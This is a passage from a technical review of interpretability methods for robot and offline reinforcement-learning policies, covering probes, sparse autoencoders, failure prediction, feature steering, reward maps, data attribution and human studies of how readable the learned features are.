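so the last frame got 1 and a frame 100 steps earlier got 0.37. The researchers then fitted ridge probes with two different splits of the data. When they split by demonstration, the test frames came from new attempts at familiar tasks. When they split by task, the test frames came from tasks that were absent from the probe's training data. The table gives R² for the best layer of each network and for several baselines:

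| Input to the probe | New attempts | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, an open robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Time-to-go | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The probes easily beat progress and time-to-go, but these are weak baselines. Progress is *t*/T and time-to-go is 1 − *t*/T, so they give a linear probe the same information. The target depends on the number of remaining steps, which neither baseline contains.

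The random projection is a stronger baseline, reaching about 70 per cent of the policies' score on new tasks. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were never trained to control a robot, nearly match the policies. Most of the signal therefore seems to be visible in the images, with little added by learning to act.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same time step, which rules out elapsed time as a shortcut. The probe on π0.5 ranked 94 per cent of 4,605 pairs correctly. As a control, the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, and accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Any probe's accuracy would fall this way, because the probe is not retrained on the random labels as it would be in a control task. Two robots can also be at different stages of a task after the same number of steps. If one has already pushed the plate into place, the probe may simply be detecting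 how the scene looks.

A value function should capture visible progress, but its output should also depend on the goal. When the researchers changed the instruction and kept the image, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7 per cent of pairs. The probe also transferred poorly to new tasks on RobotWin, another simulated benchmark. For π0.5, R² was 0.87 on new attempts but −0.85 on new tasks, which is worse than always predicting the average.

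The probe may still help choose actions. For each decision, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 short action sequences from π0.5, simulated the start of each one, and executed the most promising. On a plate-pushing task, success was 27 per cent with the policy's normal choice, 34 per cent with a random choice among the 16, and 44 per cent with the guided choice. The gain was smaller on a wine-rack task and almost absent on a drawer task. The selection rule also used the simulator's reward and success check, so the probe may account for only part of the gain. The researchers did not alter any activations, and the experiment doesn't show that π0.5 uses a value estimate on its own.

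### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations, with no labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into feature strengths α₁, α₂ and so on, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ*u*ᵢ

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and *b* is a constant vector. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use dictionaries with four times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Their loss is

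L = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Other versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The rotated robot-arm code illustrates how the penalty separates mixed quantities. A grip alone has the code (0.71, 0.71), and a lock alone has (0.71, −0.71). A dictionary with one direction for the grip and one for the lock represents either code with a total strength of 1, while a dictionary aligned with the two coordinates needs about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for each if the grip and the lock rarely occur together.

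Rotating every activation would not change this result, because the dictionary's directions could rotate with the activations, leaving every feature's strength and the loss the same. Sparse features are therefore safer to inspect than single coordinates of a code whose pretraining loss permits rotation. Forward-backward representations also allow other invertible changes, which can alter the sparse features because they stretch some directions more than others.

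A larger dictionary may also split a concept in an unhelpful way. The code for a gripped, locked drawer is (1.41, 0). Representing it takes a total strength of 2 with separate grip and lock features, but only 1.41 with a third direction for the combination. The lock feature would then stay off whenever the arm holds a locked drawer, which is when an engineer would most want to see it.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features in robot policies were memorised, meaning that they fired in a narrow set of episodes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred were. Swann and colleagues averaged all the activations of a frame before training the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues kept the activations separate and used a fixed rule to name features from a list of concepts, such as "object grasped"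 or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if the concept was present in at least 90 per cent of the feature's firings in new episodes. On OpenVLA, many names passed this test even on a new task, but none did for single neurons or for an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy. The contrast between the studies suggests that Swann and colleagues found few general features partly because they averaged the activations, though the two studies also used different criteria for a general feature.

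Even an accurate reconstruction can leave out what a policy needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that replaced activations in running policies with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68 per cent to 0. At the last layer, it fell to 35 per cent. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95 per cent at every layer tested. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that OpenVLA chooses actions from fixed bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin and leave the arm stuck.

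### Predicting failures from sparse features

Several studies use sparse features to warn that a robot is about to fail. They score these warnings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether warnings of failure come early enough to help in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on long LIBERO tasks, then restored saved moments from the failed runs and let the policy retry from each one. The point of no return is the moment after which at most a tenth of these retries would succeed. Before that point, a predictor based on sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 and one based on raw activations had 0.65, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A sensitive alarm caught 88 per cent of failures in time but went off in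 64 per cent of successful attempts. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14 per cent but caught 33 per cent of failures.

Some of this predictive power may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts to put two pots on a stove and 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a caddy, so knowing the task makes the outcome much easier to predict. The activations came from the network's first layer, where visual information that identifies the task should be easy to find.

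Individual features looked more specific. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. In the videos, this feature's activity was high when the robot stood nearly still beside its target. A vision-language model wrote descriptions for 12 feature-task pairs. Using these descriptions to identify the feature's activity in new clips gave an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. Rogers and colleagues did not alter these features, so stalling may cause the activity rather than result from it.

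Ahmed and colleagues go from detection to explanation. Their monitor tracks which named features are on, how long they stay on and how often they switch. It combines these numbers *z*ⱼ into an alarm score *s*, with weights *w*ⱼ. The difference from the average score s̄ in successful attempts is

*s* − s̄ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where z̄ⱼ is the usual value of *z*ⱼ in those attempts. Each term therefore gives one number's exact contribution to the alarm. Suppose the feature for "gripper closing next" turns on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" stays off. The monitor can then report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, where an observer would see only that it missed the bowl.

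In simulation with π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, so the features mainly detected failures rather than giving early warning. On a physical robot, the AUROC was 0.70 for a stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups, with intervals that included chance. Operators had cut failing attempts short after about two seconds, leaving few frames that showed the failure.

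The monitor's written explanations were less accurate than its alarms. They were correct about the type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on the physical stove task. The equation accounts exactly for the alarm, but the alarm is a separate model from the policy, so the equation's largest terms may not be what made the robot fail.

### Changing a feature to see what the robot does

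Ahmed and colleagues also fixed single features at a high value while the policy ran in simulation. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. For those 12, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random features had little effect.

In π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Raising a feature that reliably fired before movements in the +x direction cut the share of such movements from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name is still correct and that the inversion comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Even so, an engineer who trusted the name and raised the feature to move the arm forwards would have sent it backwards, which only the intervention revealed.

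Jin and colleagues chose features by their timing. They found turning points in the gripper's path, grouped similar ones into recurring events such as grasps and releases, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. Then they set one feature at a time to zero. The ranges cover several layers:

| Part of the policy | Success unchanged (%) | Event feature set to zero (%) | Random feature set to zero (%) |
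|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68 | 49 | 69 |
| π0.5, vision-language network | 97 | 94–96 | 96 |
| π0.5, action network | 96 | 0–15 | 73–96 |

OpenVLA and π0.5's action network clearly depend on the event features. But zeroing features chosen for one task's events did almost as much damage on other tasks, so these features probably support movement in general. Zeroing a feature can show that the policy depends on it without showing that the feature's label is right.

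Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature in π0.5 by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6 cm higher on average, and all 30 attempts still succeeded. Jin and colleagues had drawn this feature at random as a baseline, so finding it did not require their event ranking. In a small test, a real arm was told to approach either red or yellow chips. Scaling features changed how close the gripper came to the requested chips but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

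This kind of steering does not require sparse autoencoders. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used units already present in the network. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the activations, and the words closest to that vector suggest what the unit represents. OpenVLA's movements were 28 per cent larger on average when they turned up units associated with "fast" than when they turned up units associated with "slow". They also applied the method to a physical arm running the related model π0-FAST.

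A single direction may be too simple to represent quantities such as the gripper's position. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups directions into blocks, and the directions within each block switch on and off together. The researchers trained block features and ordinary sparse autoencoders on 52 million activations from the policy MolmoAct2. They then searched for the fewest features that would redirect the arm from one object to another. In new scenes, they measured how much these features reproduced of the effect of replacing the full activations.

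| Place of the change | Block features needed | Effect reproduced (%) | Ordinary features needed | Effect reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.2 | 84 | 3.5 | 82 |
| Image | 20.4 | 85 | 36.3 | 97 |
| Output position that predicts the action | 1.0 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 98 |

The blocks are less economical than they look because each contains three numbers. For the image, 20.4 blocks amount to about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the ordinary autoencoder, which also reproduced more of the effect. However, probes could recover the robot's state and progress more accurately from the best single block than from the best single feature. An engineer can rotate the three numbers within a block without changing the reconstruction, so the individual numbers are still hard to interpret.

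### The gap for self-supervised offline agents

There appears to be no published sparse-autoencoder study of a policy that learned by offline reinforcement learning on a self-supervised encoder. SPIN's probe seems to be the only direct probe of such a policy's frozen representation. The rest of the evidence comes from policies with different training:

| Study | How the policies learned | Did the researchers alter features? |
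|---|---|---|
| Landers and colleagues | Masked prediction, then offline reinforcement learning | No |
| Shelhamer and colleagues | Online reinforcement learning | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Imitation | No, but they used a probe to choose actions |
| Rogers and colleagues | Imitation | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Imitation | Yes, in simulation |
| Jin and colleagues | Imitation | Yes, in simulation and on a robot |
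| Häon and colleagues | Imitation | Yes, in simulation and on a robot |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | Imitation | Yes |

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) pretrains a sequence model on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without labels for the goals. Linear probes on the frozen model identified the current subgoal with 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent halfway through. With longer pretraining, accuracy fell again near the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated what the model encodes. The probes are correlational, so they do not show whether the model uses the subgoal information.

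Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small agent trained first by imitation and then by online reinforcement learning. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, usually by trying one rule and switching if the game rejects the move. Sparse features selected for the chosen bucket covered every decision involving that bucket, but as a group they were right only 51 per cent of the time because different features fired wrongly on different decisions. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which makes features for the chosen bucket less surprising. Tan and colleagues did not test how altering the features would affect the agent's choices.

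Results from imitation may not carry over to offline reinforcement learning, because an imitation policy has no value function. For example, an offline policy can pull a drawer sideways because its Q-network overestimates an action missing from the dataset. Researchers could look for features that activate strongly when this happens, then suppress them and check whether the estimate falls. For an agent such as TD-JEPA, they could also test whether the features stay the same across task vectors. Neither experiment seems to have been done, so the named features found in robot policies are evidence that the tools can work, but not of what self-supervised offline agents encode.

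## Explanations built into the learning method

Researchers run probes and sparse autoencoders as separate analyses after training. When choosing an action, some offline methods also produce information an engineer can read. Zero-shot methods estimate the reward for every state, which shows what task the system is pursuing. Other methods connect a decision to recorded examples.

### Maps of the inferred reward

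In a zero-shot method such as TD-JEPA, the product of a state's code ψ(*s*) and the task vector *z* estimates the state's reward, even if the state has no reward label. An engineer can therefore colour every position in a maze by its estimated reward. If only one corner is labelled as rewarding but the map shows high values in two, the engineer can spot the error before running the policy. Rotating the codes and the task vector together doesn't change the map, so the engineer can read it without knowing what each coordinate of a code means.

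Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) found in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* that TD-JEPA's maps can be too blurred to locate the goal. In two ant mazes, the estimate was high across nearly the whole room containing the goal. Maximising this estimate therefore does little to guide a policy to the goal rather than to another spot in the room. In one episode, the ant came close to the goal, doubled back and ran out of time.

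The researchers blame dense codes, in which reward-related information is spread over all 50 numbers. Many of the numbers vary for reasons unrelated to the task. In sparse-reward tasks, fewer than 1 per cent of transitions have a reward, and irrelevant numbers can correlate with those few rewards by chance. Least squares then gives the irrelevant numbers weight in *z*, which adds noise to the estimate everywhere.

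### A sparsity penalty on codes of fixed length

The remedy takes one extra line of code. The method rescales each code to the length √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates, and adds the sum of their absolute values to the loss:

*x* = √*d* ψ(*s*) / ‖ψ(*s*)‖

L_sparse = E[ |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*_d| ]

This sum is the L1 norm. An L1 penalty normally also shrinks its input, but the code's length is fixed here, so the penalty can only change its direction. With two coordinates, (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) have the same length, but their L1 norms are 1.41 and 2. With 50 coordinates, the norm ranges from about 7 when one coordinate is non-zero to 50 when all are equally large.

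A rotation-invariant penalty can't favour sparse task codes over rotated copies of them. Rotating (1.41, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), so the penalty must be the same for both codes, as it must for any two codes of equal length. The squared length, for example, is always *d*, so its gradient is zero and adding it to the loss changes nothing at any weight. TD-JEPA's existing penalty on similar codes does affect training, but it has the same limitation. Nakshbandi and colleagues also prove that TD-JEPA's whole objective stays the same when the task codes, predictors and policy rotate together.

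On its own, the L1 penalty makes large coordinates grow and small ones shrink. The threshold between them is *d* divided by the code's L1 norm. For the code (1.2, 0.75), it is 2/1.95, or about 1.03, so the first coordinate grows and the second shrinks. The other losses counteract this, and training settles at an intermediate level of sparsity.

Rotating a trained encoder's codes to make them sparser would leave every reward estimate unchanged, so sparser coordinates alone can't sharpen a map. A sharper map therefore means that the penalty changed which features the encoder learned. It doesn't show whether a person can interpret the individual coordinates.

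### Gains in performance and sharper maps

Nakshbandi and colleagues tested the method on the same 65 tasks as TD-JEPA, with exact states as input. Scores are returns for DeepMind Control, the set of simulated bodies used in ExoRL, and success rates in per cent for OGBench.

| Tasks | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, average | 661 | 714 | 648 |
| Four-legged robot | 691 | 801 | 709 |
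| OGBench, average | 38.0 | 48.4 | 39.0 |
| Large ant maze, long trips | 57.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 |
| Large ant maze, short recordings | 40.6 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Ant maze, noisy wandering | 20.2 | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Drawer and window | 38.4 | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| One cube | 34.2 | 46.0 | 79.4 |

The mean score rose in all 13 groups of tasks. About half of the gain on DeepMind Control came from the four-legged robot tasks. The method is still far behind the best alternatives at moving a cube and at learning from noisy wandering. The researchers did not test the method on images, where TD-JEPA has its clearest lead over other methods.

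The size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the table. According to the paper, every method was run with the same random seeds, but its averages for TD-JEPA and the earlier methods match those of Bagatella and colleagues to the last digit. If those scores come from the earlier paper, differences in set-up may explain part of the improvement.

To evaluate the maps, the researchers checked how well a straight line predicted the estimated reward from the distance to the goal or, on DeepMind Control, from the true reward. The sparse codes had a significantly higher R² in every group except the large ant maze with long trips. This is an odd test of accuracy in the mazes because the true reward is zero everywhere except near the goal, so a perfect map would be flat with one sharp peak and would fit a straight line badly. A high R² shows that the estimate rises steadily towards the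 goal, which may help the policy but doesn't match the labels. The distance is also measured in a straight line, ignoring the maze's walls.

A second experiment casts doubt on chance correlations as the main cause of the blur. Errors from chance correlations should shrink as the number of labels grows, but the gap between sparse and dense codes stayed roughly constant from 10,000 labels to the full dataset. Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the two encoders differ in which rewards their features can represent. In the button puzzle, the R² was near zero for both encoders, yet success rose from 15.6 to 22.0 per cent, so sharper maps don't explain all the gains.

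Nobody has tested whether people find the sparse coordinates meaningful. Nakshbandi and colleagues leave that to future work, along with whether the codes better represent anything besides distance to the goal. The penalty applies to each state's code separately, so it doesn't ensure that related states share a coordinate. It also allows the coordinates to be reordered, so a given coordinate may still differ between training runs. A first test would be to compare the coordinates from several runs and have people name them from examples, as researchers do with the features of sparse autoencoders.

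### Choosing actions from recorded examples

A reward map shows the task but not why the system chose an action. The Accountable Offline Controller, which Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bases each action on cases from the dataset. It was designed for settings such as medicine, where a doctor might want to see earlier patients who support a treatment decision. It works in five steps:

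1. Train a network to predict an outcome, such as the return, from the current observation, an action and the history. Its last layer is linear, and the vector that feeds this layer is called the belief.
2. At each decision, draw candidate actions at random, typically 100, and compute the belief for each one.
3. For each candidate, find a few logged examples whose beliefs surround the candidate's belief as tightly as possible.
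4. Find weights that add up to 1 and reproduce the candidate's belief as an average of the examples' beliefs. The distance that remains is the residual.
5. Discard the candidates with the largest residuals, typically half of them. Of the rest, take the action with the highest weighted average of recorded outcomes.

Suppose the belief is a single number, and two logged examples have beliefs of 2 and 8 and outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8. A candidate with a belief of 6 gets weights of ⅓ and ⅔, so its estimated outcome is 0.6. A candidate with a belief of 11 lies outside the range of the examples. The nearest point in that range is 8, so the candidate's residual is 3, and the controller will probably discard it.

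This filter guards against extrapolation error. On a pendulum task whose physics varied between recordings, and where scores closer to zero are better, the controller averaged −1.25 when it kept half of the candidates, −503 when it kept 90 per cent and −853 when it kept them all. With 100,000 transitions, the controller scored −1.39, compared with −1.5 for planning with a learned model, −4.1 for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and −557 for copying the single nearest example.

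Sun and colleagues then used a maze that no single expert had crossed from start to goal. Two experts had each gone from the start to one of two gates, and two others had gone from a gate to the goal. Early in the trip, the examples behind the controller's decisions came from the first pair of experts, and after the gate they came from the second pair. When the researchers gave more weight to recordings that led to the upper gate, the controller used that gate more often and its success rate stayed high, which is evidence that the cited recordings shape its behaviour.

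They also trained an imitation version on the records of more than 6,000 hospital patients to predict whether doctors gave oxygen therapy. On new patients, it was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. The test measured agreement with the doctors' decisions, not whether the treatment helped.

The cited examples and their weights fully determine each candidate's score, so the explanation is not constructed afterwards. But the belief network, which determines which cases count as similar, is still opaque. It is trained only to predict outcomes, so it may assign two patients similar beliefs because their expected outcomes are alike, even if a doctor would see little else in common. The method's error bound is similarly limited because it measures how far an estimate can be from the network's own prediction, not from the true outcome.

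### Finding the recordings behind a finished policy

Another approach starts with an ordinary trained policy and looks for recordings whose removal would change its action. This is simpler with a fixed dataset because in online learning, as *RL-IF* (2026) explains, changing one training example also changes the data that the updated policy later collects. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids this problem by tracing online decisions only to the most recent batch of data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) classifies methods by whether the training data depend on the learner.

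Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning. Removing every possible set of recordings would take far too many training runs, so they first grouped similar recordings. A pretrained sequence model turned each recording, or short piece of one, into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into eight to ten groups. For each group, they then trained a new policy on the data without that group. To explain a decision, they found the new policies whose actions differed most from the original policy's. Among these, they chose the one whose training data was closest to the full dataset, comparing a summary vector of each. The group missing from that policy's data was the explanation.

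In a small grid-world, removing a group of recordings changed the action in 2 to 14 per cent of states, and three of the ten groups accounted for every explanation. These three mostly showed how to reach goals and avoid lava. The results on the Atari game Seaquest are less convincing, because removing any group changed the action in 90 to 94 per cent of states. Such uniform changes may come more from unstable training than from the content of the missing recordings. Retraining on the complete data with a different random seed would show how much the actions vary when no recordings are removed.

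The choice of explanation in Seaquest also seems to depend heavily on the summary vectors. The group whose removal changed the summary least was cited to explain 31 per cent of decisions, compared with 4 per cent for the group whose removal changed it most. The two most cited groups accounted for 57 per cent of decisions, although removing either one slightly increased the policy's estimated value at the start of the game.

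Two teams repeated the work. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, judged the method effective. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found that the original claims held only in part and that the groups were meaningful only in the grid-world.

Later work used smaller units of explanation. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divided recordings into behaviours, such as crossing lava or approaching a goal. To do this, they used a self-supervised network that compresses sequences into discrete codes and predicts future states. They then trained a separate imitation model for each behaviour and attributed an action to the behaviour whose model reproduced it most closely. This takes less computation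 than retraining the policy but gives weaker causal evidence. If several behaviours include a left turn, a close match shows which one the turn resembles but doesn't identify the recordings that led the policy to make it. *TREX* (2026) extends explanation by trajectories to agents with several objectives.

The most exact tracing so far comes from a simple driving agent. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained it in the CARLA simulator with a table of Q-values instead of a neural network. They logged every update, so they could replay the updates without certain bad experiences, such as leaving the road, or keep the experiences and remove only their penalties. The original agent completed the full route from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they removed either the bad experiences from the last stage of training or only the penalties for them, the agent completed the route from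 none.

The researchers then examined 47 decisions at which the original agent chose a different action from one of these failing versions. In 46 cases, changing a small group of experiences made the original agent choose the failing version's action, and the median group contained a single experience. At one junction, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. Accelerating there in training episode 435 had taken it off the road. Removing that event reversed the agent's preference, while removing only the event's penalty left a slight preference for braking.

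Such precise answers are possible with a table because each update changes one entry. In a neural network, one update can change the values of many states, so an explanation may involve thousands of examples. Irfan and colleagues also replayed only the original log, whereas an agent that had learned online without the penalties would have collected different data.

For large networks, researchers usually estimate the effect of an example instead of retraining without it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that learn by imitation. Its influence score combines how the policy's expected return changes with its weights, how the loss on one demonstration changes with the weights, and the curvature of the training loss. It predicts how much the return would rise or fall without that demonstration. Policies trained on less than a third of the data, selected with this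 score, achieved leading results on a simulated manipulation benchmark. Such scores still need checking, because gradient-based estimators rely too heavily on high-loss examples unless rescaled, according to an argument by Hammoudeh and Lowd cited in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026).

### How pretraining complicates tracing

No published study appears to trace a decision through both self-supervised pretraining and offline reinforcement learning. The difficulties below follow from how the methods work but have not yet been measured experimentally.

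A recording can influence a policy through the encoder, policy training, or both. If the engineer removes one of the twenty labelled episodes and keeps the encoder frozen, only the policy changes. Removing an hour of play changes the encoder, which changes the codes of every labelled episode. A full removal test must therefore repeat both stages for each group of recordings. The sequence model used by Deshmukh and colleagues doesn't address this problem, because it only sorted the recordings and was not part of the policy.

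Influence scores don't easily extend to the first stage either. The formula in *CUPID* assumes that training has reached a minimum of a fixed loss. Latent prediction with a stop-gradient generally has no such loss, and Q-learning's targets change during training. *ATHENA* (2026) computes influence scores for a pretrained robot model, but only for the fine-tuning demonstrations, so the scores can't trace a decision back to the pretraining data.

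Similarity between examples also depends on the encoder. Suppose the engineer built an example-based controller on an encoder that did not represent whether a drawer was locked. Locked and unlocked drawers would get the same code, so the controller would present successful pulls on unlocked drawers as precedents for pulling a locked one. The residual would be zero, so the engineer could not use it to detect the error.

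Reward labels in zero-shot methods are much easier to trace. From the least-squares formula, the estimated reward of a state is a weighted sum of the labels:

ψ(*s*)·*z* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*s*) *r*ᵢ, with *c*ᵢ(*s*) = ψ(*s*)ᵀ ( Σⱼ ψ(*s*ⱼ)ψ(*s*ⱼ)ᵀ )⁻¹ ψ(*s*ᵢ)

In the earlier example with three labelled states, the estimate for "free, open" is ⅔ of its own label, plus ⅓ of the label for "holding, open", minus ⅓ of the label for "holding, closed". With labels of 1, 1 and 0, this gives 1. The weights stay the same under any change of basis, so they don't depend on what individual coordinates mean. If a map shows a high reward in the wrong place, the engineer can list the labels that contribute most to that estimate. This traces the inferred task to its sources, but it doesn't trace the encoder or the policy to theirs.

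### The locked drawer and the three questions

A reward map works as a linear probe of the representation ψ, with the reward as its target. The engineer could label states by whether the drawer is locked and fit a task vector to those labels. A clear map would show that ψ encodes whether the drawer is locked, though a high score has the same limits as for any other probe. A map for "cube in the drawer" may not show anything about the lock.

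The policy receives the task vector *z*, so changing *z* and watching the arm can test whether the policy responds to its task. The map shows which outcomes earn a reward, not how the policy tries to reach them, so it can be entirely correct while the arm pulls on a locked drawer. The example-based controller shows more directly what led to an action, since it computes the choice from the cited cases. Removing data shows what the policy learned from, but may not show which parts of the current observation the policy uses.

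Removal tests would also struggle with this fault. The arm ignores the lock because the drawer was unlocked in all twenty labelled episodes, and removing episodes cannot supply the missing case. An engineer who looked at the cited recordings might still notice that the drawer was unlocked in every one, because the recordings show the lock even if the encoder dropped it. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Nakshbandi and colleagues tested whether people can use the examples or the maps in this way to predict what an agent will do.

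## Human studies of how readable self-supervised features are

Testing whether people understand a sparse feature requires an experiment with people, even if a language model or a fixed list of concepts can suggest a name for it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested how well people understand features from six vision transformers, models that process an image as a grid of small patches. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from human labels to classify images. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned by self-supervision from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are about the same size.

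### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final representation, and a linear classifier for the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 559 images, they picked the three features that mattered most to the classifier's answer, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They explained each feature to participants by showing a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where in each photograph the feature responds.

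In one task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

Earlier studies had asked people which of two new images activates a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with example images that gave almost no information about the feature. Participants were expected to be right half the time, but they scored 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. Using these scores as baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks.

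The clicking task has no wrong image to rule out. Its score depends on *p*, the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and on *p*_μ, the same share for the heatmap's mean value:

*s* = 0.5 *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds in one small spot, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are below its mean response. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75, and a click on one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

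A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, is strictly the score for clicking on a point of average activation. Clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.35 in this example, and would average 0.5 only if half of the pixels lay below the mean. The scale therefore gives lower scores to features that respond in a small area, so it can't explain why those features were easier to find.

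The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they used CLIP to compare each description with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. The descriptions scored between 0.13 and 0.35, while unrelated texts and images score 0.19 on average. To measure agreement, they used a text encoder to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature.

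### Supervised features were easier to read

The table gives the median scores, with the clicking score multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3, self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
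| CLIP, captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP, captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four models trained without category labels on every measure of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but it ranked last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. An engineer who chose an encoder by how clear its features seemed could easily pick one whose features people understand less well.

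The size of the gap on the clicking task depends on how the researchers compute the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks against a second kind of heatmap, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4, CLIP 72.2 and ViT-S 69.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP, which were trained without category labels, overtook ViT-S, the smaller supervised model. DINOv2 remained well behind at 64.9. The plausibility result is more robust, since both supervised models still ranked highest when the researchers replaced CLIP as the scoring model with each of six others.

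Models that performed better did not tend to have more readable features. Accuracy at classifying images or outlining objects correlated negatively with all three measures of understanding, from −0.48 to −0.77, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

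Two other properties did correlate with readability. The first was how focal a feature's response is, on a scale from 0 (even across the image) to 1 (a single pixel). Models with more focal features scored higher on clicking (correlation 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

The second was broad agreement with human categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Its correlations with readability were about 0.85 on one dataset of such judgments, but weaker and not significant on another. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability. The researchers tested about a dozen properties on six models, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

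### Whether self-supervision is the cause

Self-supervision alone doesn't account for the pattern in clicking scores. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are both self-supervised, but their scores differ by 8.6 points, a larger gap than the one between DINOv3 and ViT-B. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions, also scored below ViT-B.

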